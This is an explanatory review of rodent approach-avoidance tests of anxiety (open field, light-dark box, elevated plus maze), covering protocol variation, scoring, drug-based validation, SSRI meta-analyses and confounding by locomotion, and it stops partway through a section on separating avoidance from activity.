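# Approach-avoidance tests of anxiety in rodents and why their results disagree

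## Three tests built on a conflict between exploring and hiding

In approach-avoidance tests of anxiety, a researcher puts a rat or mouse into an unfamiliar apparatus with a sheltered part and an exposed part, and records for a few minutes how the animal divides its time between them. The best known are the open field, a bare walled arena; the light-dark box, which has a bright and a dark compartment joined by an opening; and the elevated plus maze, a raised cross-shaped platform with two walled (closed) arms and two unwalled (open) arms. Pharmacologists use these tests to look for anxiolytics, drugs that reduce anxiety in people. Neuroscientists and geneticists use them to find out whether a hormone, a deleted gene or early stress makes an animal more anxious. The tests are popular largely because they need no training, hunger or electric shock. *The use of the elevated plus maze as an assay*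 (Walf and Frye, 2007) put the number of papers on the plus maze alone at more than 2,000.

### The conflict

Rats and mice explore new places, which may hold food or other animals of their kind. They also avoid bright light and open ground, where a predator could catch them, and tend to run along the walls when they cross an unfamiliar space, a habit called thigmotaxis. An unfamiliar exposed space therefore both attracts and repels them, which psychologists call an approach-avoidance conflict. In tests built on this conflict, researchers expect less anxious animals to spend more time in the exposed part (Armario and Nadal, 2013, *Individual differences and the characterization of animal models of psychopathology*).

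Liu, Xin and Xiao (2025), in *Approach–Avoidance Conflict Paradigms in Animal and Human Studies of Anxiety*, distinguish conditioned tests, which pair a reward with a punishment, from unconditioned ones, which rely on what rodents already avoid. In the Vogel test, which is conditioned, a thirsty rat gets a mild shock some of the times it drinks, and the experimenter controls both the thirst and the shock. In the open field, the box and the plus maze, the experimenter controls the surroundings but has to assume that the animal has a reason to go out into them. Gencturk and Unal (2024), in *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, report the criticism that rodents may simply prefer dark, confined places, in which case a mouse that stays in the closed arm is not in conflict.

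Armario and Nadal give the usual distinction between fear and anxiety. Fear is the response to a definite danger that is present, such as a predator, or to a signal that reliably predicts one, such as a tone that comes just before a shock. Anxiety arises when the danger is uncertain, because nothing bad has happened and the animal has no good sign of whether or when it will. An empty arena fits the description of anxiety better. According to Gencturk and Unal, fear tends to produce active escape, while anxiety tends to make the animal stay put and assess the risk, as when a rat stretches its head and shoulders out of a closed arm and then draws back. They add that researchers still disagree about which of the two a maze produces, since an animal on a narrow ledge half a metre up may treat the drop as a danger that is already present. Many researchers hedge by writing "anxiety-like behaviour".

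### The open field

The open field is the oldest of the three tests. Hall and Ballachey (1932) introduced it in *A study of the rat's behavior in a field*. In *Emotional behavior in the rat*, Hall (1934) proposed that a rat that left many droppings and moved little was fearful. Archer (1973) reviewed the evidence in *Tests for emotionality in rats and mice* and found that rodents defecated more and walked less when experimenters made the arena brighter or noisier, which gives Hall's interpretation some support.

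Most researchers now look at where the animal goes. Gencturk and Unal trace the change to a study in which rodents kept closer to the walls after foot shocks, and to later work in which drugs that raise or lower anxiety changed wall-hugging in the expected directions. The experimenter typically puts the animal in the middle of the arena, or in a corner in some laboratories, and leaves it there for 5 or 10 minutes while a camera tracks it. Software then calculates the time spent in a central zone, the distance covered there and the total distance moved. Researchers interpret little time in the centre as anxiety.

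Laboratories differ in almost every detail of the test. Sestakova, Puzserova and colleagues (2013), in *Determination of motor activity and anxiety-related behaviour in rodents*, found arenas ranging from 25 cm square for mice to 100 cm square, the usual size for rats. Researchers also choose where to draw the boundary of the central zone in their software. The zone took up half the floor in *Inter-individual differences in laboratory rats as revealed by three behavioural tasks*, and a quarter of it, a 22 cm square inside a 44 cm one, in *Sex Differences in the Anxiolytic Properties of Common Cannabis Terpenes*. An animal with no preference for any part of the floor would spend about 50% of its time in the first zone and about 25% in the second, so a figure for centre time means little without the size of the zone.

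In the list of measures that Sestakova and colleagues reproduce, total distance appears under both locomotion and exploration, and a low overall level of movement appears under anxiety.

### The light-dark box

Crawley and Goodwin described the light-dark box in *Preliminary report of a simple animal behavior model for the anxiolytic effects* (1980). They let mice run freely in an arena that was two-thirds lit and one-third dark. The main score was the number of transitions between the two chambers, counted by photocells in the opening. They wanted a quick way to detect benzodiazepines, the class of fast-acting anxiolytics that includes diazepam, and reasoned that a less anxious mouse would explore more.

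The number of transitions depended heavily on the mice's general activity and on the time of day. Gencturk and Unal describe how researchers moved towards measuring time instead, with more time in the dark meaning more anxiety. Both scores are still used, usually from a 5-minute session.

Where the animal starts also matters. Armario and Nadal distinguish a version in which the animal starts in the light and the experimenter times how long it takes to reach the dark from one in which it starts in the dark and the experimenter times how long it takes to come out. A mouse that is merely sluggish is slow to leave either side, so it looks calm in the first version and anxious in the second. *Somatostatin-Expressing Neurons in the Ventral Tegmental Area Innervate Specific Forebrain Regions* instead reports releasing each mouse in the doorway, facing the dark, in a box with two halves of equal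 size.

### The elevated plus maze

The plus maze goes back to the 1950s, when the psychologist Montgomery watched rats in a Y-shaped apparatus with walled alleys and raised open ones. Only the open alleys produced a strong conflict. Avoidance was strongest in the first five minutes, and Walf and Frye say this is why the standard session still lasts five minutes. Handley and Mithani later rearranged the alleys into a plus with two open and two closed arms, and compared the time rats spent on each kind.

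A 1985 study by Pellow and colleagues made the maze a standard test. Besides testing drugs on it, they confined rats to either the open or the closed arms for 20 minutes. Rats on the open arms froze more, defecated more and had more corticosterone, a stress hormone, in their blood than rats in the closed arms. These measures are better evidence than avoidance alone because they don't depend on where the animal chooses to go. But the rats in the closed arms also had more corticosterone than rats left in their home cages. The closed arms are less unpleasant than the open ones, but it would be a mistake to think the animal feels safe there.

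Rats, at least, seem to avoid the open arms mainly because the arms have no walls. Walf and Frye attribute rodents' avoidance to both height and open space, and Gencturk and Unal also treat the elevation as an extra source of stress, but Sestakova and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests otherwise about height. Treit and colleagues lowered the maze from 50 cm to 25 cm and then to 6 cm, and their rats used the open arms no more than before, even though a rat could step off at 6 cm.

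Walf and Frye's maze for rats has arms 50 cm long and 10 cm wide, with walls 30 cm high on the closed arms, and stands 50 cm above its base. Their mouse version has arms 30 cm long and 5 cm wide. The experimenter puts the animal on the central square, facing an open arm, and a camera and an observer record where it goes. The scores are the time spent on the open arms and the number of entries into them, given as seconds and counts or as percentages. The total number of entries, or the number into closed arms, is a rough measure of activity. Many laboratories also count head dips over the edge and the stretching posture described above.

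The procedure for this test also varies between studies. In *Differential neuronal functions of LNX1 and LNX2 revealed by behavioural analysis*, a session lasted six minutes, and an arm entry counted only when all four paws were inside. In *Healthy mice show resilience to chronic nano- and microplastic exposure*, the mouse started at the far end of a closed arm, so it had to leave shelter to reach the rest of the maze. Some mazes have a lip a few millimetres high along the open arms to stop animals falling off, and according to Walf and Frye this increases open-arm exploration.

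### Scoring one session

Suppose a mouse spends 45 seconds of a five-minute session on the open arms, 210 seconds in the closed arms and 45 seconds on the central square. Over the whole session its open time is

45 / (45 + 210 + 45) = 45 / 300 = 15%.

Many researchers leave out the centre, since a mouse standing there has chosen neither kind of arm. *Aberrant survival of hippocampal Cajal-Retzius cells leads to memory deficits* gives the formula in this form, and the same mouse then scores

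45 / (45 + 210) = 45 / 255 = 17.6%.

Others divide open time by closed time, which gives 45 / 210, or 0.21. Nothing about the mouse has changed.

The choice of formula affects comparisons between animals because they spend different amounts of time in the centre. A second mouse might spend 42 seconds in the open arms, 138 in the closed arms and 120 in the centre. Over the whole session it scores 14%, slightly below the first mouse, and so counts as slightly more anxious. With the centre left out it scores 42 / 180, or 23.3%, and counts as clearly less anxious. One remedy is the elevated zero maze, a raised ring with two walled and two open stretches and no centre. In a comparison that Sestakova and colleagues describe, untreated rats spent more time in the open parts of the ring than on the open arms of the plus maze, but the two mazes gave essentially equal results once the experimenters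 excluded centre time from the plus maze and used percentages.

### Light as part of the test

Rodents avoid bright light, so the room's lighting is part of the test apparatus. Lux is the unit for light falling on a surface, and ordinary indoor working light is somewhat over 250 lux. Sestakova and colleagues report that dimming an open field to 7 or 8 lux reduces the part of the aversion that comes from brightness, while many laboratories use 250 to 360 lux to increase it. In one study of the zero maze, mice hardly moved when the light rose above 20 lux.

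There is no agreed level. In *Indole, a Signaling Molecule Produced by the Gut Microbiota* the researchers deliberately made the open arms of a plus maze dimmer than the closed ones, to encourage rats onto them. Most laboratories do the reverse or light both alike, and the brightness itself varies widely:

| Plus-maze protocol | Animals | Light on the open arms | Light in the closed arms |
|---|---|---|---|
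| *Aberrant survival of hippocampal Cajal-Retzius cells leads to memory deficits* | mice | 5 lux | no figure |
| *Differential neuronal functions of LNX1 and LNX2 revealed by behavioural analysis* | mice | 5 lux (red light, at the centre) | no figure |
| *Indole, a Signaling Molecule Produced by the Gut Microbiota* | rats | 50 lux | 150 lux |
| *Healthy mice show resilience to chronic nano- and microplastic exposure* | mice | about 180 lux | dimmer, no figure |
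| *Somatostatin-Expressing Neurons in the Ventral Tegmental Area Innervate Specific Forebrain Regions* | mice | 200 lux | 10 lux |
| *Sex Differences in the Anxiolytic Properties of Common Cannabis Terpenes* | mice | "full overhead lighting" | no figure |

Reported light levels vary fortyfold across protocols, and many protocols don't include one. Walf and Frye warn that light affects behaviour in the maze, but even they describe the output of their ceiling lamps rather than the lux on the arms.

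*Under or Absent Reporting of Light Stimuli in Testing of Anxiety-Like Behaviors* (2022), a review of papers from 2015 to 2019, gives the fullest count. Some information on lighting appeared in 61 of 98 relevant papers on the light-dark box, 40 of 105 on the open field and 41 of 99 on the plus maze, so more than half of these papers left it out. The review's headline figure is that only 50 of the 420 papers sampled, or 11.9%, had "proper" lighting. That figure deserves less weight because the reviewers set their own standard of roughly 300 to 1,000 lux for these three tests, and none of the protocols in the table states a light level that meets it. They also acknowledge that they cannot say how many papers failed because they did not report lighting and how many because their light was outside the range. It is safer to conclude that a reader comparing two plus-maze studies will often be unable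 to find out whether the animals were tested in near darkness or under office lighting.

### Some terms

A correlation measures how closely two scores go together across a set of animals. It runs from +1, where the scores rise together exactly along a straight line, through 0, where they have no straight-line relationship, to −1, where one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two scores have in common, so a correlation of 0.3 means they share only 9%. Archer found that Hall's two measures of fear in the open field, defecation and walking, often had a negative correlation, as Hall's reading requires, but a fairly low one.

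Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from lasting differences between animals rather than from chance or temporary conditions. Researchers usually estimate it by testing the same animals twice and correlating their scores. A perfectly reliable score would rank the animals in the same order both times, but it could still measure something other than what the test was meant to measure.

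An effect size measures how large a difference is, unlike a significance test, which even a trivial difference will pass with enough animals. For two groups, the effect size is usually the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. If treated mice average 60 seconds on the open arms and untreated mice 45, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds in each group, the effect size is 15 / 30, or 0.5, and the two groups' times still overlap a great deal.

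Factor analysis is a statistical method that groups measures that vary together and treats each group as one underlying dimension, or factor. In the 1987 paper *The use of a plus-maze to measure anxiety in the mouse*, Lister tested undrugged mice in a plus maze and in a holeboard, a floor with holes into which mice dip their heads, and analysed all the measures together. The measures fell into three independent factors, which Lister interpreted as anxiety, directed exploration and locomotion. Armario and Nadal point out that factor analysis yields statistical rather than biological axes, and that the researcher chooses a name for each after looking at which measures belong to it.

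State anxiety is anxiety at a given moment, while trait anxiety is the lasting tendency to become anxious. A normally calm mouse, for example, can be highly anxious just after rough handling. One five-minute session records behaviour at one moment. Gencturk and Unal report the criticism that the three tests therefore capture state anxiety, although researchers generally consider trait anxiety closer to anxiety disorders.

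### From avoidance to anxiety

All three tests rest on the inference that an animal or group that avoids the exposed area more is more anxious. Researchers draw this inference about groups that differ only in a drug, about strains (breeding lines of laboratory animals), and about individuals within a single batch. Comparing individuals requires the most reliable scores, because there is no group average to smooth out one animal's unusual behavior in a five-minute test. Armario and Nadal complain that most studies that sort animals into more and less anxious ones use a single measure from a single test, usually open-arm time, whereas questionnaires for people often have separate scales for separate components of anxiety.

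Time in the exposed area is an ambiguous measure of anxiety because it depends on two opposed tendencies. It can rise because the animal is less averse to the area or because it is more drawn to explore it. A very curious mouse and a very calm one may therefore get the same score, which is why Gencturk and Unal suggest measuring novelty-seeking separately.

Several groups have built human versions of the tests, in which participants can also report how anxious they feel. In a plus maze that combined a real platform with a virtual drop, avoidance of the open arms correlated with the anxiety people reported at the time, with bodily signs of anxiety and with fear of heights. Sensation seekers entered the open arms more readily. Gencturk and Unal report that trait anxiety showed no association with behaviour in the maze. Liu and colleagues summarise the human plus-maze work more favourably, reporting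 that highly anxious participants made fewer and shorter visits to the open arms. Results from human versions of the open field are also mixed. People with agoraphobia, and people especially sensitive to the sensations of anxiety, kept to the edge of a real open space more than others did, but in a virtual one nearly everyone kept to the edge, regardless of trait anxiety.

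## The case from drugs for reading the scores as anxiety

The main evidence that these scores measure anxiety comes from drugs. Diazepam and other benzodiazepines calm people, and they also bring rats and mice out onto the open arms of a plus maze. Rodgers, Cao and colleagues (1997), in *Animal models of anxiety*, call drug effects the major approach to validating such tests, with diazepam or the older benzodiazepine chlordiazepoxide as the usual "gold standard". Researchers use drugs this way to establish predictive validity, which is how well a test's results match outcomes in the people or conditions it stands for.

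Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Benzodiazepines reduce anxiety in people.
2. Benzodiazepines make rodents spend more time in exposed places.
3. Nothing else that benzodiazepines do explains the extra time.
4. So the extra time reflects lower anxiety, and time in exposed places measures anxiety.

The first premise is well established but narrower than it seems. According to Rodgers and colleagues, benzodiazepines are truly effective in only one of the many recognised anxiety disorders, generalised anxiety disorder, in which people worry persistently about many things.

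Experiments can check the second premise directly by comparing drugged animals with undrugged ones. The third is much harder to establish because it requires ruling out every other effect of the drug. Benzodiazepines sedate, and in people they can also impair thinking. A mouse that doesn't notice the drop beside it may walk out along an open arm without being any calmer.

The conclusion also assumes, without saying so, that the drug acts on the same state in a mouse as in a person. Some evidence supports this. Benzodiazepines strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical messenger, in both rodents and people. Rodgers and colleagues add that vertebrates share the brain regions that detect danger and organise defence, such as the amygdala. These similarities do not establish that avoiding an open arm depends on the state a patient would call anxiety.

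### How Pellow and colleagues validated the plus maze

The first experiments with a four-armed maze were consistent with reading the scores as anxiety. Rodgers and colleagues recount that diazepam reduced rats' avoidance of the open arms, and that picrotoxin, which blocks GABA's action, increased it. Pellow and colleagues then tested a wider range of drugs in their 1985 paper, *Validation of open:closed arm entries in an elevated plus-maze*, which also reported the experiment that found higher stress hormone levels in rats confined to the open arms.

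In their tests, diazepam and chlordiazepoxide made rats enter the open arms more often and spend more time on them. Phenobarbitone, an older barbiturate sedative, had a weaker effect of the same kind. Yohimbine, pentylenetetrazole, caffeine and amphetamine, which cause anxiety in people, had the opposite effect. Antidepressants and antipsychotics had no specific effect.

This design is much stronger than giving diazepam alone. The anxiety-provoking drugs show that the score can move both ways. Amphetamine is especially useful because it is a stimulant, and should have raised open-arm time if that time simply followed an animal's general level of arousal. The 1987 study that adapted the maze to mice found much the same pattern. Chlordiazepoxide, the barbiturate pentobarbital and alcohol increased open-arm time, while caffeine and picrotoxin reduced it. Amphetamine made no difference in the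 mice, which is a weaker result than in rats but still not the rise expected if open-arm time followed arousal.

In 1985, Pellow and colleagues used antidepressants as a control. Doctors prescribed them for depression, so they were not expected to change scores on a test of anxiety. Doctors now prescribe one family of antidepressants, the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), as the first drug treatment for anxiety disorders. If antidepressants don't change a test's scores, the test therefore looks less specific to anxiety and more likely to miss useful drugs. The control was reasonable in 1985, when SSRIs were not yet in common use, but it shows how much validating a test with drugs depends on the medical practice of the time.

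Counting the drugs that give the expected result can also overstate the evidence that the maze measures anxiety. Pellow and File (1986), in *Anxiolytic and anxiogenic drug effects on exploratory activity in an elevated plus-maze*, tested newer compounds and expected the results to validate the maze further. But they chose compounds believed to act at the same cluster of GABA and benzodiazepine binding sites as the earlier drugs. If several drugs work through one receptor, their agreement is strong evidence that behavior in the maze is sensitive to drugs acting at that receptor, but it adds much less evidence that the behavior reflects anxiety.

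Researchers have since tested people in a plus maze with a virtual drop. *Cross-species anxiety tests in psychiatry* (Bach, 2021) reviews this work, in which the benzodiazepine lorazepam reduced participants' avoidance of the open arms and yohimbine increased it. These results support the assumption that the drugs have similar effects in rodents and people, at least for these two compounds.

### Two standards for a good test

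Bach distinguishes screening tests from disease models, and much of the argument over the plus maze is about which of the two it is supposed to be. A screening test only has to predict which drugs will help patients. It may work only for drugs that act on a single receptor, and it needs no conceptual connection with the illness. A company looking for a new benzodiazepine could use the plus maze this way regardless of what the mouse feels.

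A disease model has to meet a much stricter standard. Every treatment that relieves or worsens the disease should have the same effect in the model, and every treatment that works in the model should have the same effect on the disease, whatever the drug's mechanism. The symptoms should also be similar. Bach considers the plus maze and similar tests poor disease models because they don't reproduce the symptoms. A healthy mouse sensibly avoids open ground for a few minutes, whereas a person with an anxiety disorder keeps avoiding things that are harmless.

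Reading open-arm time as anxiety falls between these two uses. A researcher who deletes a gene and concludes that the mice are more anxious is not claiming that they have an anxiety disorder. But the conclusion requires a test that does more than detect benzodiazepines, because the gene may have nothing to do with GABA. The score should respond consistently to drugs that reduce anxiety by different routes.

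### Twenty-five drugs and seventeen measures

The largest check of that kind is *Reliability of common mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* (Rosso and colleagues, 2022). The team registered its plan in advance and collected 814 papers that tested, in mice, any of 25 drugs prescribed for anxiety in people. The papers covered 17 common measures from the plus maze, the open field, the light-dark box and several less common tests. A measure with good predictive validity should detect most of the 25 drugs.

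Of the 17 measures, only time in the lit compartment of the light-dark box and time on the open arms of the plus maze reliably detected the drugs. No open-field measure did, including time in the centre.

A good measure can still miss a drug's effect in many studies. If a drug has a large effect, with an effect size of 0.8, and a laboratory tests ten treated and ten untreated mice, the experiment will reach statistical significance only about 40% of the time because the groups are small. Some researchers will also have given too low a dose, or a single dose of a drug that takes weeks to work.

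Small groups don't fully explain what Rosso and colleagues found, though. The effect sizes of most drugs on most measures also varied considerably between studies, sometimes even in direction. Chance can make the effect of a working drug look weak, or occasionally reversed, but it should not do so across so many drugs and measures. Small groups are also a problem for all 17 measures, so they don't explain why time in the light did well and time in the centre of the open field did not.

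Diazepam dominates the literature that Rosso and colleagues collected, which makes the overall results hard to interpret. A measure that responds to little besides diazepam could still have a respectable average if most of the studies used diazepam. The two best measures respond to drugs from several classes, so diazepam doesn't fully explain their results. But a pharmacologist testing a new compound that doesn't act on GABA should expect less from them than their overall results suggest, because those results depend heavily on the drug that researchers had used to develop such tests.

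Rosso and colleagues conclude that their findings cast serious doubt on the predictive validity of most of the tests and on whether they measure anxiety at all. The doubt about predictive validity follows fairly directly from the data. The doubt about whether the tests measure anxiety needs more argument, because a test can measure the right thing too noisily to be useful, just as a bathroom scale that is off by five kilos in either direction still measures weight.

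### Stressors, genes and missing results

Researchers can also make an animal more or less anxious without drugs. *Concordance and incongruence in preclinical anxiety models* (Mohammad, Ho and colleagues, 2016) pooled studies of ten interventions in the plus maze, the open field and the light-dark box. The interventions were diazepam, pain, restraint, social isolation, four changes to two serotonin genes, and two changes to the system around corticotropin-releasing hormone, which sets off the body's stress response. Eight had statistically significant effects. The exceptions were overexpressing the gene for one serotonin receptor and deleting the gene for corticotropin-releasing hormone.

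The stressors matter most for the argument from drugs because they don't depend on a common receptor. If the scores responded only to GABA drugs, we would have no particular reason to expect them to change when an animal is held in a tube or housed alone. Rodgers and colleagues similarly report that, in their own laboratory, mice that had just lost a fight avoided the open arms more than other mice did. The smell of an aggressive male also increased avoidance, but by less.

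One of the genetic results is hard to reconcile with the effect of SSRIs. These drugs block the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells after its release. Mice that lack the transporter should therefore resemble mice on a permanent dose of an SSRI and be less anxious, but Mohammad and colleagues found that they were more anxious. Adam Claridge-Chang, the senior researcher, calls this "a direct contradiction" in *Anxiety over anxiety research* (2016), an account from A*STAR, the Singapore agency where several of the researchers worked. He says that about half of the papers didn't mention it.

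The contradiction might arise because the tests are misleading about serotonin, or because deleting a gene differs from taking a drug. A knockout mouse has lacked the transporter since before birth, and its brain has adapted to the loss as it developed, whereas most patients start an SSRI when their brains are largely mature. Giving SSRIs to ordinary rodents in the same tests can help separate these explanations. If the drugs reduce avoidance while the deletion increases it, the contradiction probably comes from the difference between drug treatment and lifelong genetic change, and is weaker evidence against the tests.

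Mohammad and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results and leave negative ones unpublished. The usual check is a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the average, with small ones scattered evenly on both sides. A gap on the unfavourable side suggests that some small studies with unfavourable results were never published. The plots showed this gap for diazepam, for deletion of the serotonin transporter and for social isolation.

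The gap for diazepam is the most troubling, because diazepam is the reference drug for the whole argument. It means that the published average effect is probably too high, not that diazepam has no effect in the maze. Attempts to repeat even the basic diazepam result sometimes fail, and such failures are less unusual than the literature suggests.

### What SSRIs do in the plus maze

In 2021 Bach wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated an effect of SSRIs on open-arm entries. Heesbeen, van Kampen and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of SSRIs on unconditioned anxiety*, searched for all controlled experiments that tested any of six SSRIs in any of four animal tests. For the plus maze they found 241 experiments in 105 articles and could pool the results of 100 articles. When an article gave several scores, they preferred the percentage of entries into the open arms, then the percentage of time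 spent there.

On average, the drugs reduced avoidance with an effect size of 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.67), which means the average treated animal showed less avoidance than about 68% of untreated animals. This moderate effect is far smaller than the 1.80 that Heesbeen and colleagues found for marble burying, in which researchers count how many glass marbles a mouse covers with bedding. They regard marble burying as closer to obsessive-compulsive disorder than to other anxiety disorders.

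Taken at face value, the plus-maze result makes the transporter paradox less puzzling. SSRIs seem to lower avoidance in rodents, as they lower anxiety in people, so the odd result is the one from deleting the gene. The plus-maze result also counts against the idea that only GABA drugs can affect the score.

The true effects vary widely around the average. Heesbeen and colleagues estimate their variance at 0.71 between studies and 0.15 within them, for a total of 0.86 and a standard deviation of about 0.93. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.47 with that spread, the SSRI would truly increase avoidance in roughly three in ten experiments. Sampling error would make the measured effects vary even more.

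The quality of the evidence is also poor. Of the plus-maze articles, 59% didn't mention whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random, and 70% didn't mention blinding, which keeps the people running an experiment from knowing which animals had the drug. In 24% there were signs of selective reporting, such as a measure that was described in the methods but missing from the results. The funnel plot was lopsided, although a second statistical check found no sign that significant results were more likely to be published. Heesbeen and colleagues think the true effect is probably smaller than 0.47, and they say the studies are too low in quality to support reliable conclusions.

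SSRIs had a larger effect in animals that researchers had first stressed than in healthy, unstressed ones. This fits the reading of the score as anxiety rather well, since a drug that reduces anxiety should have less effect in a calm animal. Rodgers and colleagues had described the same tendency decades earlier from a survey of 65 laboratories. The effects of drugs other than benzodiazepines were easier to detect when researchers stressed the animals before the test or made the maze more unpleasant, for instance with brighter light.

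SSRIs also pose their own problem for the third premise. Patients who take them for a long time often report emotional blunting, a weakening of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Heesbeen and colleagues suggest that a general damping of fear-related emotion might explain the drugs' effects across so many animal tests. Researchers have not yet studied such blunting in anxiety patients, but if the suggestion is right, a treated rat enters the open arm because it reacts less to everything, and lower anxiety is only part of the explanation.

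### Are these benzodiazepine tests?

Critics have long complained that tests such as the plus maze are really tests for benzodiazepines. Rodgers and colleagues quote an earlier description of them as "models of benzodiazepine psychopharmacology". The critics object partly because the reasoning is circular. If researchers keep only the tests that respond to diazepam, the surviving tests will all respond to diazepam, whether or not they measure anxiety. Such tests are good at finding drugs that work like existing ones, which Rodgers and colleagues call "me-same" drugs, but bad at finding "me-different" drugs.

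Buspirone was the standard example. It relieves anxiety in patients by acting on a serotonin receptor, and researchers testing it in the plus maze have reported everything from less avoidance to more. Results from the mouse experiments that Rodgers and colleagues review show how uneven the picture is once one leaves the benzodiazepines:

| Drug | Effect in people | Effect on mice in the plus maze |
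|---|---|---|
| Diazepam, chlordiazepoxide | reduce anxiety | less avoidance of the open arms |
| Buspirone | reduces anxiety after several weeks | less avoidance at doses that also suppressed most activity; no convincing effect in a later series |
| Imipramine (an older antidepressant) | treats panic disorder | no change after single or repeated doses |
| Fluvoxamine (an SSRI) | treats panic disorder | no change after repeated doses |
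| Yohimbine | provokes anxiety | less avoidance |
| Sodium lactate | thought to provoke panic | no consistent change |

Yohimbine is the hardest drug in the table to reconcile with the anxiety reading, because it increased avoidance in Pellow's rats and in the human maze but reduced it in three strains of mice tested by Rodgers and colleagues. They point out that yohimbine also acts on serotonin receptors, and that drugs that block its main target more selectively had little effect in the maze. This explanation may well be right, but if every misfit is explained separately after the result is known, it becomes hard to say what result would count against the test.

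Rodgers and colleagues think it "churlish" to criticise a test built around benzodiazepines for missing drugs that work in entirely different ways. This is a reasonable defence of the maze as a screening test, but it doesn't support reading open-arm time as a measure of anxiety in general. For that, the score must follow anxiety when something other than a benzodiazepine has changed it.

A better reply is that SSRIs and buspirone take weeks to help patients, but most animal experiments with such drugs have used a single dose. Some people even feel worse for a short period after starting an SSRI. If one dose does nothing for a patient's anxiety, a valid test should show no effect after one dose, so that result does not count against the tests.

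This reply is sound in principle, but the data don't support it very well. In the table, imipramine and fluvoxamine failed even after repeated doses. Heesbeen and colleagues also found that the length of treatment made no detectable difference to the effect of SSRIs in the maze. If a single dose reduces avoidance as much as a long course does, the drugs work on a different timetable in the maze than in patients. Heesbeen and colleagues say this may mean that the maze has limited predictive validity for the length of treatment, but they think a shortage of data is the more likely explanation, since they counted only seven articles out of 105 that involved more than a week of treatment.

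Some of the failures may also be weaker evidence than they seem. A laboratory would need about 70 animals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.47, and most experiments of this kind use far fewer. One negative study of fluvoxamine is therefore compatible with a modest real effect.

Rodgers and colleagues put more weight on scoring. They record where a mouse goes and also count the stretching postures it uses to assess risk. Benzodiazepines tended to reduce these postures at doses too low to increase open-arm activity, and low doses of buspirone reduced them too. Two serotonin drugs that provoke anxiety, mCPP and TFMPP, had no convincing effect on open-arm scores but clearly increased the cautious postures. According to Rodgers and colleagues, the extra scoring takes about five minutes per animal. It seems an easy improvement, but recording a dozen behaviours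 gives a researcher more chances to find one that changes in the expected direction.

Their other defence is the narrower claim that the maze is better suited to generalised anxiety than to panic. They point out that drugs for panic disorder had no effect in their maze, and neither did substances thought to provoke panic. To their credit, they use negative results from both kinds of substance. But buspirone and SSRIs also treat generalised anxiety, so the mixed results with those drugs remain a problem even for the narrower claim.

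Time on the open arms and time in the light respond to several classes of drug, and stressors also affect behaviour in these tests, so the complaint that the scores respond only to benzodiazepines is wrong. A milder complaint is better supported, that benzodiazepines work in the plus maze much more reliably than other drugs that help anxious patients. Bach notes that for decades such tests have produced a steady flow of promising compounds but no clinical innovation. The tests may not be the only reason, since a drug can work in mice and fail in people because their brains differ, but this record gives little reason to trust the tests for drugs with unfamiliar mechanisms.

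### From drug effects to differences between animals

Even if every drug affected the scores as predicted, the argument would be incomplete. The drug experiments show that lowering anxiety, or something close to it, changes the score. Researchers often infer the reverse, that a difference in score reflects a difference in anxiety, in animals that have had no drug.

Diazepam might lengthen open-arm time by reducing anxiety while the differences among untreated mice come mostly from curiosity, or from how much each mouse moves. Similarly, alcohol slows people's reactions, so a reaction-time test can detect whether a group has been drinking. But the same test doesn't measure drunkenness among sober people, whose slow reactions come from age, tiredness or lack of practice.

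The size of this gap depends on the comparison. If a researcher stresses half of a batch of mice and those mice avoid the open arms, the pooled results on restraint and isolation give some support for reading this as anxiety, since the groups in those studies also differed by a known treatment. The gap is wider for comparisons between strains, which differ in many ways at once, and widest for comparisons between single animals from the same batch. Drug experiments compare group averages and treat the differences within each group as noise, so they cannot show that the mouse with the lowest score among its untreated cage mates is the most anxious.

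## Separating avoidance from how much the animal moves

A mouse has to walk to reach an open arm, the middle of an arena or the bright side of a light-dark box, so anything that changes how much it walks can change its score, even if it is just as wary of exposed places. Counts of entries and crossings depend on movement most directly. The time spent in each area also depends on movement, because an animal that hardly moves stays near where the experimenter put it.

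In drug experiments, a change in how much the animal moves is the most obvious alternative explanation to a change in anxiety, because benzodiazepines sedate and other drugs stimulate. The same problem affects comparisons between strains, sexes and individual animals.

### Percentages and closed-arm entries

The usual correction for the plus maze is to divide open-arm entries by all arm entries. These invented mice show what the correction does:

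| Mouse | Open entries | Closed entries | Total entries | Open entries as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6 | 14 | 20 | 30% |
| Stimulated | 12 | 28 | 40 | 30% |
| Sedated | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Calmer | 11 | 9 | 20 | 55% |
| Stimulated and less choosy | 16 | 24 | 40 | 40% |

The stimulated mouse enters the open arms twice as often as the control, but it also enters the closed arms twice as often. It would look less anxious by the raw count of open-arm entries, but the percentage of entries made into open arms is the same for both mice. The percentage is less reliable for the sedated mouse, which has barely moved. Its score of 50% makes it look much calmer than the control, but one more entry would change that to 33% or 67%, depending on the arm, so the score is mostly due to chance.

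Counting closed-arm entries reveals this case. Researchers use them as an index of activity, reasoning that a mouse needs little courage to enter a walled arm, and a fall from 14 to 1 is a clear sign of sedation. Many laboratories have used total entries this way, which Rodgers and colleagues consider an error. The total includes open-arm entries, so it can rise because a mouse has lost its fear of the open arms.

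Closed-arm entries can also mislead. The calmer mouse in the table is as active as the control, but it makes a third fewer closed-arm entries because it has redirected five of its trips to the open arms. Rodgers and colleagues discuss an imaginary drug that increases open-arm visits and reduces both closed-arm entries and rearing up on the hind legs. If total entries haven't changed, the mouse has probably just moved its exploring elsewhere, although the reductions look like partial sedation. It rears less because mice rear almost entirely in the closed arms. The argument is sensible, but it relies on total entries, which they criticise as a measure of activity. A researcher needs all the counts, and preferably the distance walked and the time spent motionless.

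The last mouse in the table is the hardest to interpret. The percentage of entries made into open arms corrects for a stimulant's effect on movement only if the drug multiplies open and closed entries by the same number. Half the arms are open, so a mouse that entered arms at random would score about 50%. A drug that makes mice run around with less regard for location will therefore raise the percentage from 30% towards 50%, and the mice will look less anxious.

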